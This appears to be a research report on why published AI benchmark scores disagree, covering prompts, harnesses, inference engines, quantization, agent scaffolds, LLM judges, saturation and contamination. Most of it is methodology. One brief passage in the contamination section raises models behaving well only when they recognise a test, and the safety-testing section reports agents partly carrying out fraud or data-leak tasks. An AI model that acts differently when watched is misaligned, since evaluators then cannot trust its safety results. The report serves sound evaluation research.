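Two published accounts of the exercise also contradict each other. Seah and colleagues report that Model E did worse at higher temperatures and that Model F was largely unaffected. UK AISI's shorter summary, *International joint testing exercise*, has the two models the other way round. Someone probably swapped the labels. Seah and colleagues' report includes the scores at each temperature, so readers can see which version the data support, but someone with only the summary would choose the wrong settings for both models.

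Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise that might have filled the gap. Matching scores, such as CAISI's and DeepSeek's on GPQA-Diamond, are useful but may overstate how well institutions agree, because a tester checking its own set-up will investigate a mismatch and try again.

### How often published scores disagree

Much more data is available from testers who didn't coordinate. In their audit for Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported a score for the same model on the same metric. The scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of these cases (51.9%).

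This is the largest direct comparison so far, and it gives buyers good reason not to treat published scores as interchangeable. It is much less clear what it shows about the quality of testing, because the organisations may have used different prompts, token limits or numbers of examples, as the three institutes did on SQuAD2.0. Some may also have made mistakes, as on GSM8K. Most records lack the settings needed to tell these cases apart, so 51.9% can't be read as an error rate.

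The threshold is also the same however many questions a benchmark has. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of Cybench's 40 tasks, and two testers with identical set-ups try each task once. Their scores will differ by more than 5 percentage points, or two tasks, about 58% of the time by chance alone. On the much larger GSM8K, a 1.6-point difference may be real but falls far below the threshold. A fairer audit would compare each gap with its uncertainty, as E_n does, and use a paired comparison where item-level records exist.

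The share also depends on the denominator. Of all the model-benchmark combinations for which more than one party had reported a score, only 7.2% crossed the threshold, presumably because many of them don't have two scores on the same metric. The 51.9% figure is more relevant to a buyer with two comparable scores, but it would be misleading to say that half of all AI evaluation results fail to replicate.

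The 181 groups are also not a random sample. Outside testers probably choose popular models, and they may be more likely to check a score that looks suspicious, which would raise the rate of disagreement. But some may copy the developer's settings and reproduce its mistakes, which would lower it.

The audit provides little evidence about the tests where agreement is most in doubt. Reuel and colleagues found that results reported only by the developer were most common for agentic benchmarks, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. A buyer who wants to compare two institutions' scores for a new coding agent will often find that only its developer has published a score.

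## Where the differences between evaluators come from

A buyer with two conflicting scores for one model needs to know what caused the gap, because a software fault calls for a different response than a deliberate choice of prompt. The possible causes are easiest to see by following a single question through a test. One question in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation and offers four answers. The correct answer is A, that the crisis damaged support for the American model of political economy and capitalism.

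Two testers can differ at every step of an evaluation. The test harness picks a question from the dataset, puts it into a prompt and sends the prompt to a server that runs the model. It then extracts an answer from the model's response, marks it and adds the mark to an average.

### The question and the prompt

Two testers may not even ask the same questions, as Batzner and colleagues found with the questions about product listings in HELM. If a model gets half of all such questions right and each tester draws 1,000 at random, their scores can differ by as much as

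1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 4.4 percentage points

in 95% of cases, even if they do everything else identically.

Testers who ask the same question may word the prompt differently. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023) compares three programs that ran the MMLU benchmark: Stanford's HELM, EleutherAI's harness, and the original code from the University of California, Berkeley. For a question on US foreign policy, the Berkeley and Stanford programs opened the prompt with a line naming the subject. EleutherAI's left that line out and put the word "Choices" before the four answers, which the other two didn't.

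Such details may have almost no effect on scores or a very large one. In an extreme case, *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which changes to spacing, capital letters and separators moved accuracy by up to 80 percentage points on some benchmarks. The Berkeley and Stanford prompts also differed slightly, but LLaMA 65B scored 63.6% with one program and 63.7% with the other.

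When a developer doesn't publish its prompts, outsiders can't check how they affected the results. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gives the example of Google's Gemini, which scored 71.8% on MMLU in Google's own paper and 65.22% when outside researchers tested it, though both tests gave the model five solved examples. According to Stanford CRFM, many developers published too little about their prompts for anyone to recreate them.

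Harnesses also have different default settings. For GPQA-Diamond, EleutherAI's harness uses a temperature of 0, while two of OpenAI's programs use 0.5 and 1.0, according to *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, The Decoder's report on tests by Epoch AI. One model's score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration.

Running the test more often doesn't close this kind of gap. Epoch AI ran the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA-Diamond 16 times and got an average score of 55%, with a margin of 3 points. Anthropic had reported 65%. Epoch AI thinks the settings differed, but it couldn't tell which ones.

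### How the harness reads the answer

The best-known disagreement about a benchmark score arose because three evaluation programs, or harnesses, derived the same model's answers in different ways. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the harness has to turn these probabilities into a choice of A, B, C or D.

Suppose that, where the answer to the financial crisis question should begin, a model gives the irrelevant word "Zygote" a probability of 30%, the letter A 25% and the letter D 5%. The three programs would treat this as follows:

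- The Berkeley code compared only the four letters. It would choose A and mark the model right.
- HELM took the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. It would get "Zygote" and mark the model wrong.
- EleutherAI's harness, in its version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, including their text. It multiplied together the probabilities of all the tokens in each answer.

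Answer A has twelve words after the letter, and answer D, that the crisis reduced global use of the dollar, has eight. If each word is one token with a probability of 50%, the two complete answers have probabilities of

0.25 × 0.5¹² ≈ 0.00006 for A and 0.05 × 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.0002 for D.

EleutherAI's harness would therefore choose D and mark the model wrong, even though the model gave the letter A five times the probability of the letter D. Testers could reduce the advantage D gets from being shorter by averaging the log probabilities over each answer's tokens, which would make A win again in this example.

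Hugging Face ran several models through all three programs:

| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | EleutherAI harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The gap between EleutherAI's scores and the others varied by model, so adding 15 points to each score would not have corrected them. LLaMA 65B scored much lower in EleutherAI's harness than in the other two, but GPT-NeoX 20B scored higher there than in the others, where it got roughly the 25% expected from guessing. The ranking also changed, with Falcon 40B beating LLaMA 65B in EleutherAI's harness but losing to it in the other two. HELM and the Berkeley code agreed closely, probably because the five solved examples in each prompt taught the models to answer with a letter, so they rarely began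 with a word like "Zygote" instead.

EleutherAI's contributors then changed their MMLU test to match the original, and Hugging Face began recalculating its leaderboard. Naming the harness does not fully identify the method, because versions of the same harness can differ. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user reported that a later version of EleutherAI's harness would raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average, because the earlier version split text into tokens incorrectly.

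Many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, so testers have to let these models write an answer and extract the result from the text, as the three institutes did with GSM8K in the 2024 pilot. This avoids the problem with long answers but makes the score depend on how much the model is allowed to write. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two runs of the same model on the same mathematics benchmark, with identical prompts and scoring. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens, because nearly every response stopped before it reached an answer, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

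A limit on output length that cuts off only the longest 5% of answers is more dangerous than one that drives the score near zero, because the score looks normal and testers have little reason to suspect a problem. It also lowers some models' scores more than others, since models differ in how much they write before answering.

### The software and servers that run the model

Two testers who use the same prompt and the same method of reading answers may still run the model on different software. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) counted 200 inference engines, the programs that load a model and produce its output. They ran five open-weight models on four benchmarks, using five of these engines and a reference program. They kept the prompts, the hardware and the models' numerical precision constant, and set the temperature to 0 so that the model would always choose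 its most probable token.

Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the median gap between the best and worst engine was 3.3 percentage points. The largest gap was 16.6 points, for a small DeepSeek model on GSM8K. The model scored 78.47% with the reference program and 61.87% with Ollama, a popular engine for running models on personal computers.

Most of that gap came from hidden defaults. Ollama added a start-of-text marker to every prompt, even when the researchers set it to leave prompts unchanged. Removing the marker raised the DeepSeek model's score by 7.35 points. Ollama also penalised the model for repeating tokens, which is presumably a handicap in arithmetic, where a model has to repeat numbers. Turning off the penalty raised the score by 11.67 points. The two gains add up to more than the original gap, so they must overlap or interact.

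Engines can still produce different outputs when their default settings are made the same. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so (a + b) + c can give a slightly different result from a + (b + c), and engines add numbers in different orders to save time. The difference is usually trivial, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model outputs, and every later token depends on that one.

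These numerical differences do not consistently raise or lower scores. Several engines save work by storing calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reusing them. When Pape and colleagues turned this off, the DeepSeek model's GPQA-Diamond score rose by 3.54 points with the Ollama engine and fell by 0.51 points with llama.cpp. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so these changes amount to a net gain of seven correct answers and a net loss of one.

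Repeated runs with one engine would not have exposed these differences, because the DeepSeek model scored 61.87% on GSM8K in all twelve of its runs with Ollama. Comparing average scores also understates the disagreement. The DeepSeek model's GSM8K score differed by 16.6 points between Ollama and the reference program, but its answers differed on 27% of the questions. The ranking of models was more stable. Of the 20 rankings from five engines on four benchmarks, 19 matched the reference program's. The engine therefore matters less to a buyer choosing between two very unequal models than to one who requires a minimum score.

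The second study of engines, by Masoudian and colleagues, tested three models with only 1–1.5 billion parameters. About 39% of the variability that users see with default settings could come from the engine. The rest came from random sampling and default settings that testers can match. As in the first study, no engine was consistently inaccurate. The engine vLLM reproduced the reference scores almost exactly for a Meta model and a Google model, but its scores for an Alibaba model differed by 2.5 points on average. Both studies used small models, so their figures may not apply to the largest systems.

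### One model from several providers

Most buyers rent a model from a provider, and the provider makes some choices they can't see. One is quantization, storing a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it runs faster and costs less to run. Masoudian and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantizing to 4 or 8 bits lowered accuracy by 2–8 percentage points.

*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services that all offered gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Scores ranged from 80.5% to 86.2% on the programming benchmark HumanEval+ and from 41.5% to 51% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The AIME gap is 9.5 points, although the paper elsewhere gives it as 12.5.

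Thirteen of the services ran the model with 16-bit numbers and six with 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit services averaged 9 points lower on AIME and 5.5 points lower on another set of mathematics problems. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 9 points is about three problems. Chance is a less likely explanation because the 8-bit services scored lower on both tests, but the services may also have differed in other ways.

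Gao and colleagues could also detect the 8-bit services without grading answers. They sent 1,024 fixed prompts to each service and compared the probabilities of its output tokens with those from a 16-bit reference. On a scale where 100 means identical, the 16-bit services averaged 99.7 and the 8-bit services 92.1. A buyer could use this check to find out whether its provider runs the version of a model that CAISI tested.

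*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that providers also offer different variants of the same open-weight models and set different limits on how much text a model can read at once. A test with short questions would not reveal a low limit, but a buyer who wants the model to read long contracts would soon notice it.

The software developer Simon Willison argues for a conformance suite, a set of tests that providers or their customers could run to check that a service handles a model correctly. The suite can't simply require identical answers, because a model's output can vary even at a temperature of 0. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, has built one for its own model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that the suite includes AIME because long answers expose faults that short benchmarks miss. Moonshot plans to publish each provider's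 results. If it does, buyers would have some evidence that their provider's service matches the model that was evaluated, so they could accept an existing test of a Kimi model with more confidence.

### Marking the answer

After the model has answered, testers can still calculate different scores from the same output. One example is the perplexity of Llama-2-7B, 5.47 per token or 8.79 per word. A reader can convert one figure into the other, but only with the number of tokens and words in the text:

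perplexity per word = (perplexity per token)^(tokens / words).

The published figures imply that Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits the text into about 1.28 tokens per word. For OPT-6.7B, which has a perplexity of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word, the figure is about 1.05. Llama-2-7B's errors are therefore averaged over more tokens, which lowers its perplexity per token. Its perplexity is 50% lower than OPT-6.7B's per token but only 28% lower per word. Llama-2-7B is better by both measures, but the per-token comparison exaggerates its lead.

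Programs that grade agents can mark correct answers wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service task in which a user cancels two flight reservations and asks what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, the sum of $402 and $306. The grading program failed it because the program was looking for 1628, which included the cancelled flights.

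Experts who audited 112 tasks from τ²-Bench disagreed with the official verdict on 11. The agent should have passed eight tasks that were marked as failures and failed three that were marked as passes. These errors partly cancel, so the agent's overall score was only five tasks, or about 4.5 percentage points, too low. That may be acceptable to a buyer who needs only the average, but someone who wants to know which tasks the agent can handle would have the wrong answer for about one in ten.

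### What changes an agent's score

Evaluations of agents can differ in all the ways that evaluations on single questions can, and also in the scaffold. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* finds that scaffolds greatly affect agents' scores. TinyFish's *What a benchmark score actually contains* reports that Claude Opus 4 scored 64.9% with one scaffold and 57.6% with another on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants.

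Even the computer an agent runs on can affect the result. Anthropic found that a strict memory limit can stop a task the agent would otherwise have completed, because of a brief spike in memory use. The public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, uses a system that allows such spikes. A tester with a stricter system could therefore get a lower score with the same model, prompt and scaffold.

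The International Network's July 2025 exercise on agents measured the effects of several other settings. In its cybersecurity part, the institutes changed one setting at a time for Models E and F, and Seah and colleagues report these results:

| Setting | What happened to the success rate |
|---|---|
| Temperature, raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about two-fifths, and Model F changed little |
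| Token limit, doubled from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Attempts per task, ten instead of five | Little further reduction in uncertainty |
| Tools, with Python or the command line removed | No significant effect in the main analysis |
| Prompts, with two alternatives that encouraged reasoning | No significant effect in the main analysis |

The temperature result may depend on a setting that the institutes didn't vary. Model F was configured not to choose very improbable tokens and Model E wasn't, so raising the temperature could degrade Model E's output more. A specification that fixed only the temperature would leave this difference in place.

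Raising the token limit hardly helped Model E, even though it had run out of tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench tasks, because it tended to repeat a plan that had already failed. A better agent might use the extra tokens productively. UK AISI later found that fixed budgets lead evaluators to underestimate newer agents, which suggests that many now do, so institutes shouldn't treat 2.5 million tokens as a general standard.

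Removing a tool made less difference than expected because the institutes took away only the agent's direct access to it. Python was still installed, for example, and the agents learned to start it from the command line. This workaround increased token use on Intercode about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. Two institutes with different tools might therefore report similar scores but very different costs.

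Changing the prompt had no significant effect, but scores were lower with the alternative prompts. On Intercode, Model E scored 67.5% with the original prompt and about 62% and 63% with the alternatives. Model F's score fell from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8%. These drops could be due to chance, but the exercise was too small to rule out a real effect of several points.

A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Both models failed one Intercode task on all ten attempts. In the attempt that the institutes examined, the agent couldn't download a file that people could open in an ordinary web browser. An institute whose test computers could reach that website might have got a higher score, and readers couldn't have learned why from its published settings.

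### When a model judges an agent

The other part of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Singapore ran two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and people marked the same records. The institutes kept the LLM verdicts off the main marking sheets to avoid influencing the human markers.

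The better judge disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Their average disagreement rates were about 23% and 28%, according to UK AISI. Disagreement tended to be highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were too lenient in most languages, but in Mandarin both were stricter than people, so testers can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

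In one typical dispute, agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask for more details. Human evaluators counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some LLM judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. A clearer marking guide could settle such cases, but not those where a judge's verdict contradicts its own reasoning. In one case, a judge noted that the agent had started the task but still recorded the response as an outright refusal.

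The human marks are also an imperfect standard, because markers sometimes disagreed about whether the same actions were harmful or whether a task was malicious. Two honest institutes could therefore report different safety scores from identical transcripts. If they share the transcripts, they can at least find the disputed cases and decide whether those cases matter to them.

A pass could also mean different things. Refusing a task counted as a pass if the task was malicious and a failure if it was harmless. Seah and colleagues note that some agents did less harm in Farsi because they couldn't operate the translated tools. An institute that accepted the Farsi result as evidence of safety might find the next, more capable version of the model more dangerous.

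### How much a single run is worth

Some variation remains even when one tester repeats the same test with the same settings. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one agent 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks in which agents use online tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

Both the agent and the judge contributed to this spread. In each run, the agent could act differently, and the benchmark's software had a language model write new marking criteria for every task, which an LLM judge then applied. Because every run repeated both steps, the figures don't show how much of the variation came from each. The researchers could have separated the two by marking one set of stored transcripts several times.

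There is also a hint that whole runs were better or worse than others. If the agent had a fixed chance of passing each task and the tasks were independent, the standard deviation could be at most

√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) ≈ 4.7 percentage points.

It would be smaller still if some tasks were easy and others hard, as they surely were. The observed 5.4 points could exceed this limit by chance, since 23 runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. But something that affected many tasks at once, such as a slow online service, would also explain it.

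An institution that accepts one run of this benchmark should attach a 95% margin of about

1.96 × 5.4 ≈ 10.6 percentage points

to the score. The margin for a comparison is wider, because both scores vary. If two agents each have one run and the same standard deviation, the gap between them has to reach about 15 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If one agent is really 5 points better than the other, the worse one will still come out ahead about a quarter of the time.

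Averaging five runs reduces the margin for one agent to 4.7 points, and averaging ten reduces it to 3.3. Detecting a 5-point gap between two agents would take about nine runs of each, which may be expensive. A buyer that already has one run from another institution could add four of its own and average all five, provided that both used the same settings. Repeating the test is useful here even if the first tester made no mistake.

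More runs can't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time. In the audit, experts disagreed with 29 of the 95 LiveMCPBench verdicts they reviewed, or 30.5%. Across all four benchmarks, they disagreed with 92 of 496 verdicts, or 18.5%. Some of the researchers work for the company CoreThink AI, and the paper also presents their own competing benchmark, so they had a reason to look for faults in the existing ones. They have promised to release their full records, which would let others check the disputed verdicts.

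The remedy for a disagreement therefore depends on its source:

| Source of difference | Measured or calculated size | Does a common specification remove it? | Do more runs remove it? | Do shared transcripts remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions under one name | Up to about 4 points for two random samples of 1,000 | Yes, if it lists the questions | No | No, but they reveal it |
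| Prompt wording | From almost nothing to about 80 points | Yes | No | No, but they reveal it |
| Method of reading the answer | 15 points for LLaMA 65B on MMLU | Yes | No | Yes, if they include what the method needs, such as probabilities |
| Limit on answer length | 93 points in an extreme case | Yes | No | No, but they reveal answers that stop early |
| Inference engine | Median of 3.3 points, maximum of 16.6 | Mostly, if it fixes the engine and its hidden defaults | No | No |
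| Quantization | 2–8 points | Yes, if the provider discloses it | No | No, though output probabilities can reveal it |
| Formula for the score | Perplexity of 5.47 or 8.79 | Yes | No | Yes, if they include the total error and the token and word counts |
| Scaffold | 7 points for Claude Opus 4 on GAIA | Yes | No | No, but they help to explain it |
| Faults in the test environment | Signs of faults in 13–40% of failed attempts | Only if someone finds and fixes them | No | No, but they often reveal them |
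| LLM judge | Disagreed with people on 15–41% of agent tasks | Partly | Only the random part | Largely, because people can mark the answers again |
| Random variation between runs | Standard deviation of 5.4 points on LiveMCPBench | No | Yes, gradually | No |

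## Whether a shared test and its results stay informative

A benchmark can become less informative each year even if two institutions agree on its every setting. As more institutions rely on a test, developers have more reason to train for it, and any mistake in it misleads more people. A score can also go out of date when the company behind a model changes something after the test.

### How Humanity's Last Exam became easier

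Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, reported a best score of 8.0% on the full set, by OpenAI's o1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. In less than two years, the exam had stopped supporting the claim that AI couldn't answer expert questions.

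The two scores overstate the change a little. Tools such as web search raised the score of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, from 56.8% to 64.7%. The 8% was also low partly because the test's makers tried candidate questions on the models of the time and kept those the models got wrong. Each of these explains at most a small part of the 66-point rise, and Phan and colleagues had expected rapid progress.

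The exam's name also refers to several sets of questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* describes an early version with 2,700. Scale AI later removed questions whose answers were easy to find online and replaced some of them from a backup pool. In 2026 the makers issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran it on Claude Opus 5.5, which got 78% on reasoning and 58% on knowledge, or 68% overall. If the set had four reasoning questions for every knowledge question, the model's overall score would have been 74%.

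Some of the original questions were faulty. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts check all 2,500, with help from several AI models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7–10 points higher on average after the corrections, and 30–40 points higher on the questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong. If those questions account for the whole gain, they made up roughly

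8.5 / 35 ≈ 24%

of the exam. A model that made no mistakes might then have scored not much above 75% on the original version, so 74.2% could be closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

The corrections come from Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models and so has an interest in how those models score on the exam. A buyer may therefore prefer HLE-Diamond.

### Contamination and training for the test

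A model with web access can look up a benchmark's answers during the test. According to a digest of one of Anthropic's model reports, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another model check the transcripts for copied answers, and marked confirmed cases wrong.

Contamination during training is harder to catch, because a transcript doesn't show where the model learned an answer. Benchmark makers can add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test in their training data and remove it. But keeping any public text out of that data is difficult, as the Canadian AI Safety Institute points out in its ISED-published guidance on what evaluators should share. Developers can also use released questions to generate similar ones for training, and the new questions might not contain the canary string.

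The institute therefore recommends keeping some questions back and comparing a model's scores on the public and hidden parts. Suppose a model gets 70% on 2,000 public questions and 62% on 500 hidden ones. The 95% margin of error for the gap is about

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 2,000 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 500) ≈ 4.7 points,

so the 8-point gap is unlikely to be chance. With only 50 hidden questions, the margin would be about 14 points and the same gap would prove nothing. The comparison also assumes that the two parts are equally hard. How much to withhold is still under debate, but the institute thinks that only withholding a large share would substantially reduce the risk.

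Developers can also raise a score without seeing the questions. If a benchmark asks models to repair faults in open-source software, a developer can train its model on thousands of similar repairs. This isn't cheating, and the model may become more useful, but its score may rise faster than its skill at other programming work. The researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the industry knows much more clearly how to raise scores than how to create meaningful tests (*Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, 2026).

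A steep rise in scores doesn't show which of these happened. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026. Claude Fable 5 later scored 88% on a revised version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Evaluators can check how far such a gain extends by giving the model a new test of the same skill.

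Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. This matters most for safety evaluations, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would still score well. Well-known public questions are presumably the easiest to recognise.

### When a test stops separating the best models

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are near the highest score anyone can reach. They studied 60 text benchmarks, using the five best scores on each. If *s*₁ is the best score, *s*₅ the fifth best, and *SE* the standard error of the difference between them, their saturation index is

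S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²).

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. It reached 0.7, the study's threshold for high saturation, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

That count depends heavily on how the uncertainty is estimated. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, the index is calculated as if a test with *n* questions had only √*n*. If the top five models score between 90% and 94% on a benchmark with 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, using √198 ≈ 14 questions gives a standard error of about 10 points and an index of 0.86, which counts as high saturation. Using all 198 gives a standard error of 2.7 points and an index of 0.11, which counts as low saturation.

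Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice by using the full number of questions instead. Only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, but the order of the benchmarks changed little. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated. The index also treats the best score so far as the maximum, so a hard test would count as saturated if the top five models all scored 20%.

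The most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and its number of questions. The effect of size partly follows from the saturation formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. The effect of age was modest. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of a similar age.

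Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks and found that keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference to whether a benchmark stayed informative. They advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is far too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

Saturation is a bigger problem for some users than for others. A buyer who only needs a model that scores 90% on GPQA-Diamond can still use the benchmark, and an institute can still use it to check its set-up, as CAISI did with V4. But the benchmark is much less useful for choosing among the best models, so Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its index in September.

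A stricter scoring rule can make an easy test informative again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find simple, in groups of four related prompts. The top five models got 96–98% of the prompts right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a group counted only if the model succeeded consistently.

### One flaw in everyone's results

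τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-Bench, tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Its scoring program checks whether the agent leaves the company's database in the right state and, for some tasks, whether the reply contains certain text. In one airline task, a customer wants a refund. The agent should look up the booking and refuse if the ticket is non-refundable, which changes nothing in the database. The task has no required text, so an agent that does nothing at all also passes.

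*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent that simply printed all the data passed 40% and 9.6%. The same year, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported scores for 14 models on 50 airline tasks, including these:

| Agent | Airline tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
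| Claude Opus 4 | 44% |
| An agent that does nothing | 38% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 30% |
| o3 (medium effort) | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10% |

The low scores are still somewhat informative. The do-nothing agent passed 19 of 50 tasks and GPT-5 passed 15, so GPT-5 failed at least four tasks that it would have passed by doing nothing, probably because it made changes that it should have refused to make.

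The high scores are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 tasks, but up to 19 of those may have required no action. It therefore passed somewhere between 8 and 27 of the other 31 tasks, or 26% to 87%. A buyer with task-by-task records could work out the exact figure.

Corrections have been piecemeal. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses a set of 25 validated questions and notes that several versions of τ-bench exist. Choosing sound questions protects new results, but nobody seems to have published corrected versions of the 2025 airline scores. Benchmark makers could prevent this flaw by requiring a suitable reply on tasks where the agent should refuse. They could also publish the score of an agent that does nothing beside the other scores, which would have shown every τ-bench user the problem.

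### Public, secret and fresh questions

Outsiders could find the τ-bench flaw because they could read the tasks and the scoring rules. Keeping questions secret makes such discoveries less likely. A third design is to publish only a specification of the topics, difficulty and marking rules, from which evaluators write or generate new questions for each round of tests.

| Design | Comparability | Secrecy | Trust |
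|---|---|---|---|
| Public questions | High at first, but contamination can affect some models more than others | None | Anyone can check the questions and the marking |
| Secret questions held by one body | High if that body tests every model in the same way | Good, unless the developer sees the questions during the test | Users have to trust the body |
| Fresh questions from a public specification | Lower, because some sets will be harder than others | Needed only until the test is over | Anyone can check the specification, and later the used questions |

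MLCommons published the prompts for an early version of its safety benchmark, partly to reduce duplicated effort, according to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024). But it left out specialised terms for particular hazards, which made the prompts less effective, and it already expected later versions to be partly closed, as AILuminate now is.

Test questions may not stay secret when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer receives every prompt in plain text. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation of Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the foundation didn't want to expose its private questions to Anthropic's data retention requirement. Developers, in turn, don't want to hand over a valuable model for someone else to test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne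 (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside testing needs to protect both sides.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes running tests inside protected hardware, where the evaluator can't copy the model and the developer can't read the questions. The first trial, in 2024, was tiny: the UK's institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined ran the old model GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. In August 2026, Google DeepMind was piloting the approach on a Gemini Flash Lite model with Singapore's institute, OpenMined, MLCommons and the evaluation group AVERI, according to Collab365's *Google tests model benchmarks without revealing questions*. If this works for large models, an institute could test many hosted models on the same questions and keep those questions secret.

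It would not help outsiders find mistakes in the questions. As a partial remedy, Canada's guidance suggests that evaluators who withhold a dataset explain how they built and validated it, and perhaps publish made-up examples. The institute would also let evaluators share more with trusted bodies, such as governments, than with the public, and give developers the details of any weakness so they can fix it. A government institute might therefore have enough evidence to accept a secret test that a private buyer would have to take on trust.

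Fresh questions avoid much of this conflict, because evaluators can publish them after use. The main difficulty is comparing scores from different sets. For a model that gets 70% right, scores on two random sets of 200 questions can differ by 9 points. To reduce this problem, evaluators can run the same open-weight model on every set. If that model scores 60% on one set and 55% on the next, the second is probably harder, and they can adjust other models' scores accordingly.

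Artificial Analysis updated AA-Omniscience, its test of knowledge and false answers, by removing questions that were public or too easy, correcting others and adding new ones. Models scored 2 points lower on average, so the old and new results stayed fairly close. However, AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, far more than most benchmarks. New questions also cost more when each one needs an expert, as in Humanity's Last Exam.

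A sensible compromise would be to keep each new set secret until the tests are over, then publish it and replace it. Akhtar and colleagues recommend something similar, with hidden subsets that change over time. Institutions would also need to agree on when to replace a set. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop AI safety benchmarks, found no established norms for when to revise or retire them.

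### When a result expires

V4 is an open-weight model, so anyone can keep a copy of the files that CAISI tested, and its 90% on GPQA-Diamond will remain true of those files. The developer of a hosted model can change it without changing its name, so an earlier score may no longer apply. The customer is also buying a system that includes hidden instructions, tools and safety filters as well as the model.

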